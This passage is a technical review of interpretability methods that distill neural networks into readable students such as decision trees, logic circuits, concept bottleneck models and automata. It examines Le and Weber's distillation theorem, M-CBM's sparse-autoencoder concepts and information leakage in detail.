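Le and Weber prove that no cleverer tree avoids this. They consider only graphs whose possible edges are 1–n and the pairs 1–v and v–n. On the way to a leaf that answers "no", the tree must find that 1–n is missing and that at least one edge of every pair is missing. That fixes at least n − 1 edges, so each "no" leaf covers at most a fraction 2^(−(n−1)) of the graphs. The correct answer is "no" for a fraction ½·(3/4)^(n−2), because three of the four combinations for each pair give no route. Therefore

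number of "no" leaves ≥ ½·(3/4)^(n−2) ÷ 2^(−(n−1)) = (3/2)^(n−2).

For 100 vertices, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ leaves.

### Features made by running the whole algorithm

One could unroll the l rounds into one tree and apply Boix-Adserà's algorithm, but its running time is exponential in the tree's depth, which can be of order rˡ if the update rule has depth r. Le and Weber keep the rounds instead, which requires a new kind of candidate feature. A clause S of the update rule may depend on bits from the previous round, so it is not a function of the network's input. They get a function of the input by running the complete algorithm with S as the rule, so that a vertex gets a 1 exactly when S holds for it, and they write the final answer as Aˡ[AND_S](x). Their assumption, local-iteration alignment, is that the linear representation hypothesis holds with bound τ for this function for every clause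 S on a path from the root of the true rule.

The rule can differ between vertices because its first tests identify the vertex, and a separate tree for that vertex follows. The search phase begins with one clause per vertex, which specifies only that vertex. It then probes, discards and extends clauses much as the tree algorithm does.

The assembly phase has to build all n trees together, because the source network's answer depends on all of them. For every combination of one clause per vertex, S₁, …, Sₙ, it estimates

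P(all n clauses hold and f(x) = 1) − P(all n clauses hold and f(x) = 0),

where f is the network. A dynamic program then looks for the n trees that agree best with the network. A list of 200 clauses per vertex gives 200ⁿ combinations, which is already 6.4 × 10¹³ for six vertices.

According to the theorem, this procedure PAC-distils the network in time polynomial in

sⁿ, 2^(nrl), d, m, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B,

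where s is the size of the rule, d is the number of bits it can read, and m and B are the number of entries and the maximum length of φ(x). The cost is exponential in the number of vertices. For six vertices, six rounds and trees of depth 2, the factor 2^(nrl) is 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹. Le and Weber present the theorem as a result in complexity theory and make no claim that the method scales. They call it efficient only when n and l are fixed and r is small. The reachability rule does not stay within those limits as n grows, since vertex n needs n − 1 questions. They conjecture that in a setting this general the exponential dependence on n is unavoidable, and suggest that a single rule shared by all vertices might cost less.

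Fixing n makes the theorem weaker than it sounds. A graph with six vertices has 15 possible edges and six starting bits, so there are only 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) inputs, few enough to run the source network on all of them. The theorem is interesting only because the setup also allows extra input bits that the rule can use, so d can grow while n stays fixed.

The features themselves also pose a problem, because the probes can only remove clauses about vertex n. In the reachability example, the tree for vertex 2 contains the clause {the vertex is 2, edge 1–2 is present, edge 2–n is present}. If this clause is the rule, every vertex other than 2 always gets a 0. The answer is the bit at vertex n, so the feature is 0 for every graph, and the weight vector w = 0 represents it perfectly. The clause therefore passes its probe, but so does every other clause about vertex 2, such as {the vertex is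 2, edge 5–7 is present}, which has nothing to do with the rule.

This invalidates the proof's bound on how many clauses survive. Le and Weber adapt Boix-Adserà's counting argument, which works only if each feature contains the parity of the clause's variables, and a feature that is always 0 contains no parity. The assembly phase also has a gap. Dynamic programming works for a single tree because each leaf contributes to the agreement independently. With two or more rounds, changing one branch can alter what happens later at every vertex, so the best choice for one branch depends on the rest. The printed proof therefore doesn't establish the stated running time, although a different choice of features might repair it.

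### Six vertices, six rounds

Le and Weber tested the method on graphs with six vertices and six rounds. At each depth from 2 to 5, they drew a random tree for each vertex and trained a five-layer residual network, 1,000 neurons wide, on the resulting algorithm. They then fitted a probe for every clause in the true trees, first with no limit on the weights and then with ‖w‖ ≤ 0.001. They also ran a simplified version of the full distillation procedure, which keeps the k best-fitting clauses at each step, with k between 10 and 200.

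| Depth | Source accuracy | Clauses in the true trees | Probe error, no limit | Probe error, ‖w‖ ≤ 0.001 | Student accuracy | Student's agreement with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 42 | 0.206 | 1.935 | 74–76% | 75–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 90 | 0.330 | 1.270 | 90–91% | 90–91% |
| 4 | 88% | 186 | 0.097 | 0.469 | 63–68% | 65–70% |
| 5 | 78–79% | 378 | 0.060 | 0.218 | 66–69% | 74–75% |

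The probe errors are averages on test inputs. Le and Weber say that low error under the limit would be evidence for their assumption, but the errors are not low. At depths 2 and 3, they exceed the error of the zero vector, which satisfies any limit. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the mean squared error of w = 0 is the share of inputs where the feature is 1, so it cannot exceed 1 (if the code uses −1 and 1, it is exactly 1). The fitting procedure evidently failed to find even this solution, so these figures are weak evidence about the network. The limit of 0.001 is also much stricter than the theorem requires, since the running time is polynomial in τ. A test with limits of 1, 10 and 100 would have been more informative.

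Without a limit, the errors are smaller but still don't support the assumption. If the features are 0 or 1, predicting ½ every time gives an error of 0.25, which is better than the 0.330 at depth 3. The lower errors at depths 4 and 5 may only reflect how rarely long clauses hold. If a clause with k literals held on a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, always predicting that fraction would give an average error of 0.099 at depth 4 and 0.064 at depth 5, almost exactly what Le and Weber measured. This comparison is rough, because running a clause for six rounds changes the frequencies. The probes also trained for only 100 steps, and longer training might have helped. But the theorem's algorithm allows an error of at most about 0.002 for its first probes and less for later ones. With average errors of 0.06 to 0.33, the algorithm would reject at least some of the true clauses, along with everything that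 extends them.

Probing more clauses didn't produce better students. At depth 2 with k = 200, the search probed all 1,734 possible clauses, yet the student was right on only 75.7% of inputs, so accuracy must have been lost after the search. The program kept about 200 of the 289 clauses for each vertex and built two candidate trees per vertex from them, which left 64 combinations for the final choice. At depth 3 it built only one candidate per vertex, which left a single combination.

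The scores are hard to judge because there is no comparison with a student that gives the same answer for every graph. If the true answer is 0 for three quarters of the graphs, a student that always answers 0 scores 75%. The students also did better at depth 3 than at depth 2, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on which random trees Le and Weber drew. Boix-Adserà's experiment, by contrast, recovered nearly all its trees perfectly.

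### One rule for every vertex

When all vertices in a graph follow the same rule, there is only one rule to find, whatever the graph's size. In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) trained graph neural networks to imitate three classical algorithms step by step. They added a layer that had to predict concepts they had chosen in advance, then extracted logical formulas relating these concepts to the output. For breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting vertex, the formula was that a vertex becomes visited if it has a visited neighbour. For a graph-colouring algorithm, the formulas extracted after training on 20-vertex graphs gave the right output at 98.9% of steps on 100-vertex graphs.

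These rules are short because the concepts already perform much of the computation. "Has a visited neighbour" combines an edge and a bit for every other vertex, which is what makes a tree over the raw inputs so large. But Georgiev and colleagues had to know which concepts the algorithm needs and supply their correct values during training. The method builds a readable network from the start and can't be applied to one that has already been trained.

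*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained graph network, such as one that classifies molecules. It fits a decision tree to predict the network's answer from its last-layer activations, averaged over the vertices. This tree selects a few informative activations and a threshold for each. Each vertex then gets a label that records the shape of its neighbourhood and which of its selected activations reach their thresholds. A second tree predicts the network's answer from the labels that occur in the graph, and further trees translate the labels into properties of the input. In a toy example, the final rule puts a graph in class 1 if some vertex has exactly two edges.

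The labels don't match the first tree's tests exactly. That tree chose its thresholds for averages, and one vertex can reach a threshold even if the graph's average does not. Still, the method uses the network's activations, and Geng and colleagues measure fidelity on the final rules that people read. They show why this matters with an earlier method, GraphTrail. It had 66% fidelity on a set of molecules when scored on its abstract concepts, but none of the molecular fragments it offered as explanations was chemically valid. By the stricter measure, *LogicXGNN* improves on earlier methods by more than 20% on average.

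### Logic circuits trained by imitation

Boix-Adserà names shallow logic circuits as a possible next target for the search-and-assemble plan. A circuit consists of gates such as AND and OR. Checking whether one vertex can reach another within two steps in a 100-vertex graph takes only 196 two-input gates. Circuits are harder to assemble than trees because a circuit can use one gate's output in several places, and the best choice for that gate depends on everything that uses its output.

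*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) distills neural networks into logic circuits without extracting any features. The student has three parts. The first turns measurements into bits by comparing them with learned thresholds. The second consists of layers of gates, and each gate applies a logical operation to two earlier bits. The third counts how many of the gates assigned to each class output 1 and predicts the class with the highest count.

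Training by small adjustments requires gates that can change gradually. During training, each gate is therefore a weighted mixture of eight possible operations, and each of its inputs is a mixture of eight possible connections. Training alternates between adjusting the operations with the wiring fixed and adjusting the wiring with the operations fixed. At the end, each gate keeps a single operation and two inputs. The difficulty is that the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers of mixtures. Suh and Jha try to strengthen it by having the student imitate the source's output probabilities as well as the true labels:

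loss = α·T²·KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α)·(loss on the true labels).

Here p and q are the class probabilities of the source and the student, and KL measures how far q is from p. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely classes count for more, and α sets how much weight imitation gets.

The sources were small ordinary networks trained on 20 public data sets, many of them medical. Suh and Jha tried four versions of the method, which differ in how they choose α and T and in whether imitation applies in both training phases or only one. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on five of the data sets.

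| Data set | Source | Circuit trained on labels alone | Four distilled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 59.9–74.9% |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 75.7–86.6% |
| Heart failure | 73.3% | 67.0% | 59.9–72.6% |
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 70.0–75.5% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 71.2–75.4% |

The best of the four distilled circuits beat the circuit trained on labels alone on 17 of the 20 data sets, tied on two and lost on one. This comparison overstates the benefit of distillation, because the best circuit was chosen for each data set by its test score. Each version alone won on only 9 to 11 data sets. Distillation can help a lot, as on the liver data, but nobody can tell in advance which version will help or whether any will.

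The circuits are far smaller than their sources. On the hepatitis C data, the source needs about 9 million basic logic operations per prediction, while one distilled circuit needs about 2,300. That circuit has a balanced accuracy of 93.6% and uses four of the 12 measurements. Suh and Jha trace its decision for one patient, whom it classifies as diseased by eight votes to seven. The votes for disease come from a level of one liver enzyme above 40.62 units per litre and levels of two others below certain thresholds. A doctor can check conditions like these, but for a decision this close would also need to know what produced the seven votes for "healthy".

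This explains the circuit's decision but not necessarily the source's. Suh and Jha report accuracy on the true labels but not how often the circuit and source agree. On the letter data, the gap in balanced accuracy means that even the best circuit must disagree with its source on at least 21% of cases, averaged over the classes. On the heart data, the best circuit is more accurate than its source, so the two also disagree. The method works on real measurements and doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee fidelity or provide evidence about the source's internal steps. Suh and Jha suggest that future work match the source's intermediate stages.

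Two other papers also target logic circuits. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) trains a network that exactly computes a combination of AND, OR and XOR gates, without distilling an existing network. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) starts from a trained attention network, the type used in language models, and converts its internal features into true-or-false statements. Logical rules over these statements then replace every block of the network, including the attention steps. The approach relies on the idea that the data for any one task use only a small part of the network, so a small circuit can describe that part.

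## Image classifiers rebuilt on concepts taken from their own activations

A readable model of an image classifier needs features that are easier to interpret than pixels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "black mask across the eyes", and then classifies the image from those concepts alone. The second step is usually a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept adds to the score for each class.

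Building a concept bottleneck model requires choosing its concepts. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, used data sets in which people had marked the concepts in the images. Later methods ask a language model for a list, which is cheaper but less reliable. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues found that lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show, and "medical report", which never appears in the data. Even a sensible list can leave out the details that separate two similar classes. It also reflects what people expect a classifier to look for, which may differ from what a particular network has learned.

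An early method used concepts chosen by people but read them from the network's own layers. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) fit a predictor for every concept at every layer and keep the best layer for each concept. They then train a student model, either a decision tree or a logistic regression, to predict the network's answers from the predicted concepts. For a network that recognised the shape and size of simple drawn figures, the student matched the network on 99.3% of test images, with concept labels for only 100 training images. For a network that recognised 200 bird species, the student used 112 concepts and matched the network on 74.4% of test images. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network relied on information outside those concepts. Poor concept predictions may also explain part of the gap, since at least four concepts were wrong in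 a quarter of the test images.

De Santis and colleagues build their Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM) on concepts extracted from a trained image classifier's activations with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

Single neurons make poor concepts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It takes the vector a of activations in one layer, computes a vector h with one entry per candidate concept, and rebuilds the activations from h:

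h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights W_E and W_D and the offsets b and b_E are learned. Each row of W_D is a direction in activation space, and these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the average over all images of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, λ times the sum of the entries of h, pushes most entries to zero, so each image uses only a few dictionary directions.

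A toy case shows why this can work. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and an image contains a beak, a wheel, a leaf or none of these. With none, both activations are 0. Otherwise they are

- d₁ = (1, 0) for a beak
- d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) for a wheel
- d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2) for a leaf.

Suppose the autoencoder uses these three directions in both W_E and W_D, with all offsets at zero. For a beak, the encoder computes d₁·d₁ = 1, d₂·d₁ = −1/2 and d₃·d₁ = −1/2. ReLU turns this into h = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly d₁. The same calculation works for wheels and leaves, so two neurons represent three concepts.

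The linear representation hypothesis fails for these concepts because it requires an exact linear fit. The three directions sum to zero, so a weight vector that gives 0 for both a wheel and a leaf also gives 0 for a beak. A linear score with a cut-off can still detect beaks, since d₁·a is 1 for a beak and never above 0 otherwise. The ReLU provides such a cut-off, but the encoder's outputs are exact only if the concepts don't occur together. If an image had both a beak and a wheel, the activations would be d₁ + d₂ and the encoder would return (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right concepts but at half strength.

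De Santis and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the last layer before the output in three classifiers: one for birds (the CUB data set), one for skin lesions (ISIC 2018) and one for the thousand everyday categories of ImageNet.

| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Training images | about 6,000 | about 10,000 | about 1.3 million |
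| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Dictionary entries | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Entries active per image, on average | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Concepts left at the end | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

The researchers kept the dictionaries small because every entry costs money to name and check. Only the ImageNet dictionary is larger than its layer. No single setting worked for all three data sets, so they adjusted each autoencoder by hand and looked at samples of its entries.

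Many entries never become active, or hardly ever do. To decide which to drop, they pass the rebuilt activations through the classifier's original last layer and compute

recovered loss = 1 − (loss with â − loss with a) / (loss with zeros − loss with a).

The score is 100% if the rebuilt activations work as well as the real ones, and 0% if they work no better than a vector of zeros. Pruning removes rarely active dictionary entries as long as the score falls by no more than about one percentage point. After pruning, the score was 89.4% for birds, 99.4% for skin lesions and 97.6% for ImageNet. The dictionaries therefore keep most of what the classifiers need, but the scores don't show that each entry is a single concept or that retraining would find the same ones.

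### From dictionary entries to a new classifier

The remaining steps turn the entries into a concept bottleneck model:

1. **Name.** GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, receives ten images that strongly activate an entry, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second group are chosen to look similar to the first. GPT-4.1 proposes a short description, which may not be the name of a class.
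2. **Merge.** Entries whose descriptions are nearly identical become one concept.
3. **Annotate.** For each concept, GPT-4.1 marks up to about 1,000 images as showing it or not. Half of them activate the entry strongly and half do not activate it. The images come in grids of 25, alongside a reference grid of the 25 that activate the entry most.
4. **Predict concepts.** A new layer learns to predict these marks from the classifier's activations. The rest of the classifier stays frozen.
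5. **Predict classes.** A final layer learns the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

Annotation is the most expensive step, at about 14 cents per concept, or $370 for ImageNet.

A simpler design would use the autoencoder's dictionary entries directly as the bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues reject it because an entry's name is only a guess about what the entry responds to. For example, a few concepts for one type of mole mention skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the lesion. Training new predictors on annotated images should bring each score closer to its name, but it also moves the score further from the dictionary entry found in the network.

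The reported parameter counts match a concept layer that is purely linear. If G holds its weights and V the weights of the final layer, then, leaving out constants, the original classifier and the student compute

original class scores = W·a

student class scores = V·G·a.

The student is therefore the original network with its last layer split into two. In the bird model, 11.69 million of its 11.89 million parameters are unchanged. People can read V and the names attached to G, but they can't see how the network gets from pixels to a. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that concept prediction remains a black box.

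The final layer also learns from the true labels rather than the source network's predictions. M-CBM therefore builds a readable classifier from the network's features, but it is a less direct way to find out how the network itself classifies images. De Santis and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, which is how often the student's predictions match the network's. On birds, the network is 76.7% accurate and the sparse student 73.7%, so the two could agree on anywhere from about 50% to 97% of images.

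### Information leakage

A concept bottleneck can reach high accuracy even if its concepts mean nothing. Suppose a classifier decides from a single activation, a₁, and the student has two concepts with nonsense names:

"bird pizza" = a₁ + a₂

"bird lamp" = a₁ − a₂.

Half the first score plus half the second is exactly a₁, so the student can match the classifier on every image while its explanations are in terms of pizza and lamps. This is information leakage, in which the final layer uses information in the concept scores that their names don't describe.

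Sensible names don't prevent leakage, because a score can take many values and so carry much more information than a yes or no. The final layer can undo the concept layer whenever the concept directions span the space that the activations occupy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for random concepts in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. ("Post-hoc" means that the bottleneck is added to a network that is already trained.) If the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concepts are almost certainly enough to reconstruct them exactly. The ImageNet student has 2,648 concepts for 2,048 neurons, so without a limit on its final layer it could probably copy the original classifier whatever the concepts were.

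Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random concept layers of increasing size and trained only the final layer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As the layers grew, accuracy rose towards that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Published methods with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

A sparse final layer makes leakage harder. In the example above, a class that may use only one concept cannot recover a₁. An existing measure of sparsity counts the non-zero weights per class. With few classes, however, this also restricts the total vocabulary, since three classes with five weights each can use at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts that matter in each decision. For image i and class r, the contribution of concept k is

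u_k = |score of concept k on image i × weight of concept k for class r|.

With the contributions sorted from largest to smallest, the number of contributing concepts, or NCC, is the average over all images and classes of

the smallest κ for which u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ 0.95 × (the sum of all contributions).

For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the five largest contributions to the correct class were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for black wings on a light grey body. The other 273 concepts added up to about zero. If each of them was negligible, the contributions total 8.52. The first three concepts cover 94% of that total and the first four cover 97%, so this decision counts as using four concepts. De Santis and colleagues train the final layer with different sparsity penalties to reach a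 chosen NCC, such as 5.

An NCC of 5 is an average, so some decisions use many more concepts. The bird student still has 271 concepts with at least one non-zero weight. Explaining why one class scored higher than another also requires the contributions to both.

A low NCC doesn't prevent a concept from standing in for a whole class. An earlier method, VLG-CBM, assigns each concept to certain classes and checks for it only in images of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the resulting model still came close to the original classifier's accuracy with an NCC of about 1.5. If only shrikes can have the label "bird pizza", a predictor trained on that label learns to detect shrikes. When they labelled every concept across all classes, accuracy dropped sharply.

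In the same test on M-CBM, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. Accuracy with random phrases was still far above chance at low NCC, so sparsity reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

### Accuracy with five concepts per decision

The table compares the methods at an NCC of 5. Balanced accuracy matters for skin lesions because some types are much rarer than others.

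| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| M-CBM with an open annotator | 71.4% | 67.3% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| VLG-CBM, labelled across all classes | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | too costly |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, better of two versions | 48.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

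VLG-CBM and LF-CBM get their concepts from a language model. DN-CBM also uses a sparse autoencoder, but it only works with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so its low scores may be partly due to the different source network.

M-CBM is the most accurate of the concept models on every data set, but it remains 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points behind the original classifiers. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis says that this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability still needs work. M-CBM's accuracy rises to 74.2% on birds and 73.6% on ImageNet when averaged over NCC levels from 5 to 30. But random phrases do about as well on birds at most of those levels, so the results at an NCC of 5 are better evidence that the concepts themselves are useful.

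De Santis and colleagues also measured how well the student predicts its own concepts. They calculated the chance that it scores an image labeled as showing a concept higher than one labeled as not showing it. Guessing would give 50%. M-CBM averaged 90.0% on birds, 80.6% on skin lesions and 88.9% on ImageNet. GPT-4.1 also labeled the test images, so these figures show that its labels can be learned but don't test whether they are correct.

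The version with an open annotator replaces GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, whose weights can be downloaded. InternVL3.5 gave vaguer names, so more concepts merged, and the bird student had 195 concepts instead of 278. Concept prediction on birds fell from 90.0% to 74.5%, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 points at an NCC of 5, and by 0.2 points averaged over NCC levels from 5 to 30. If the classifier depended on what its concepts mean, much worse concepts should have reduced its accuracy more. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 15.4 points. De Santis and colleagues suggest that birds and skin lesions are more prone to leakage because telling their classes apart takes less information.

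The explanations can help find errors in the student. In one case, the student mistook another kind of skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the classification. This explains the student's mistake, but the original classifier might not make the same one.

### When machine-made labels do no harm

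Accuracy is weak evidence that concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, so Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept predictors directly. They call a predictor faithful if it is the best available predictor of the true concept. This differs from a student's faithfulness to its source network, because a score could track "red belly" perfectly even if the source network does not use that feature.

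Their main result concerns labels that come from a machine. For one concept and one image, let t be the true label, l the machine's label and p the predicted probability. Suppose that p comes from a linear layer with the usual logistic loss, and that training reaches the minimum. Then for every neuron j,

average of (p − l)·a_j = 0.

To be the best fit to the true labels as well, the predictor would need the average of (p − t)·a_j to be zero. Since p − t = (p − l) + (l − t),

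average of (p − t)·a_j = 0 + average of (l − t)·a_j.

The difference l − t is the labelling error. The machine's labels therefore do not change the optimum if they are correct, or if their errors are uncorrelated with every activation (and average to zero, when the layer has a constant term). The more uncorrelated errors there are, the harder the optimum is to find with few images. If a labeller instead marks "boat" in every picture that contains water, and some neurons respond to water, the predictor learns to detect water.

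Schmalwasser and colleagues use random mistakes as their example of harmless errors, but random label flips pull the predicted probabilities towards 1/2. A flip turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so the error is negative when the concept is present and positive when it is absent. The error is therefore correlated with the concept and with any neuron that tracks it. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, even a perfect predictor would learn to answer 75% or 25% instead of 100% or 0%. The yes-or-no answers can still be right, because the probabilities stay on the correct side of 1/2.

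They tested this on generated images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. They trained concept predictors on labels from several sources, then added two kinds of final layer. The first learns from data as usual. The second applies the correct rule from concepts to classes, so it works only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
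|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO are general-purpose vision models. With the learned final layer, accuracy is at least 99% in every row, so it doesn't show the differences between rows. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule is little more accurate than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these artificial images. Its predictor can still be right about 85% of the concepts because "absent" is usually the correct answer.

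The vision models' errors were clearly correlated with the activations, both here and on 50 of the human-labelled attributes of the bird photographs. However, the average size of the correlation poorly predicts how much the errors harm the results. It was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues say this criterion favours Grounding DINO, but its labels led to by far the worst result under the correct rule.

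They also tested concept predictors trained on images from elsewhere. When the training images were accurately labeled but looked very different from those in the task, a predictor was right on 98% of images like its training images and 77% of the task's images. With such predictors, the correct rule classified only 21% of objects correctly. M-CBM largely avoids this problem because GPT-4.1 annotates images from the classifier's own data set.

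### Applying the condition to M-CBM

Neither paper tests whether GPT-4.1's labels meet this condition. M-CBM comes close to the setting of the proof because it has a linear concept layer and a logistic loss. However, its loss gives more weight to whichever label is rarer, and its pipeline selects images to annotate by their activations rather than at random. For M-CBM, the condition is therefore that the label errors are uncorrelated with the activations over the selected images, after weighting.

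The labels clearly contain errors. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with the human labels for 293 bird attributes, such as crown colour. It agreed with them 69.5% of the time with a reference grid and 65.9% without one. Showing it one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of annotating ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, each of which came from a single non-expert who had to distinguish, for example, a red belly from a rufous one.

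The labeling errors are likely to correlate with the classifier's activations, because the reference grid contains the images that most activate a dictionary entry, and the entry is a function of those activations. Suppose an entry responds to birds on bare branches, and GPT-4.1 names it "long tail" because most of the birds in the examples have long tails. The reference grid then makes GPT-4.1 more likely to mark "long tail" for other birds on branches, even when their tails are short. Such errors make the name less accurate, but they can also make the concept score more faithful to what the network represents.

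De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference images for a bird attribute with images that showed a different attribute, and checked whether GPT-4.1 then marked the wrong attribute as well. It wrongly marked 23.2% of the images with the planted attribute and 19.8% of ordinary ones, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.157). They conclude that the effect is negligible, but with one planted image per grid and 293 grids, the experiment could easily miss an increase of several percentage points. It also used correct attribute names, so it doesn't test the case where the name is a wrong guess.

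A more direct test would use the human attribute labels to check whether GPT-4.1's errors correlate with the bird classifier's 512 activations. Until someone does this, the names in an M-CBM explanation are best treated as hypotheses, which readers can check by looking at each concept's highest-scoring images.

Another way to deal with labelling errors is to avoid labelling individual images. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also find concepts with a sparse autoencoder and name them with a language model, but their source network is CLIP. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so they approximate each image's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few concept names. The weights are the concept scores. Across 11 data sets, the resulting classifiers averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's full activations.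 Systematic errors in how CLIP matches images to words would still distort the concept scores. The method also selects concepts that reconstruct the activations as well as possible, so high accuracy is again weak evidence that the names are right.

### Rules for tables and linear models for games

For tabular data, short rules can replace names from a language model. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train an ordinary network, train a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer, and retrain the output layer on the reconstructed activations. They then multiply the weight matrices of the decoder and the output layer, which are both linear, so that each class score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's entries. Unlike M-CBM, this student uses the entries themselves. To describe an entry, they collect the training examples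 that activate it strongly and fit a simple rule that picks out as many of them as possible.

They tested this on census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from six numbers such as age, weekly hours and capital gains. The student has 21 entries, of which an average of eight are active for each person, and a rule has about two conditions. It is right 82.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the original network and 84.3% for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees. On a second task, predicting which customers will leave a bank, the student reaches 86.1%, compared with 85.7% for the original network.

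Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but the rules only partly describe the entries. The rule "26 or younger, with an education level of at most 12" covers 73% of the people who strongly activate its entry. In their worked example, the model predicts high income for a 48-year-old with very large capital gains. One of the active entries has the rule "24 or younger and at most 31 hours a week", which is false for this person, yet the entry adds 1.38 to the score for low income. Someone who read only the rules would misunderstand that part of the calculation. The weighted sum of activations is exact, but the rules only approximate when those activations are high.

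Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, apply the idea to networks that play video games. Such a network is called a policy, because it maps each screen to an action. They find concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables,

A ≈ U·V, with no negative entries in U or V.

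The rows of V are patterns of activation that serve as the concepts, and U records how much of each pattern is present. Because no entry in U or V can be negative, the patterns can't cancel each other, so they tend to correspond to separate parts of a picture. The method needs non-negative activations, which any layer ending in a ReLU provides.

The student is a set of sparse linear models over these concepts. For each screen, it selects one model, which alone determines the action. In Pong, for example, one model could apply while the ball approaches and another while it moves away. To understand an action, a reader has to follow only one short weighted sum, but also needs to know why the student selected that model. The student as a whole can behave in ways that no single linear model could.

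Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the method on Car Racing, Pong, Breakout and Ms Pacman. They report that the linear models rely on the same features as the source policy and reproduce its behaviour in critical states. Agreement in those states matters more than average agreement, because a linear model's actions determine which screens come next. A single wrong move can lead to situations the source policy would never have reached, and agreement on ordinary screens does not show whether the two would agree there.

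## Recurrent networks turned into automata and Python programs

Most of the source networks so far take inputs of a fixed size. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and can continue for as long as symbols arrive. It stores what it needs from earlier symbols in a vector called the hidden state. At step t it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = g(hₜ),

where xₜ is the new symbol, hₜ the new hidden state and yₜ the output. A decision tree with a fixed number of questions can't match such a network on sequences of every length, so the student also needs a memory and a rule for updating it.

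The simplest student of this kind is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. A table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol, and each state has an output. For example, a DFA needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to compute the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. A 1 switches the state, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and the output is 1 in the state "odd".

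### Grouping the hidden states

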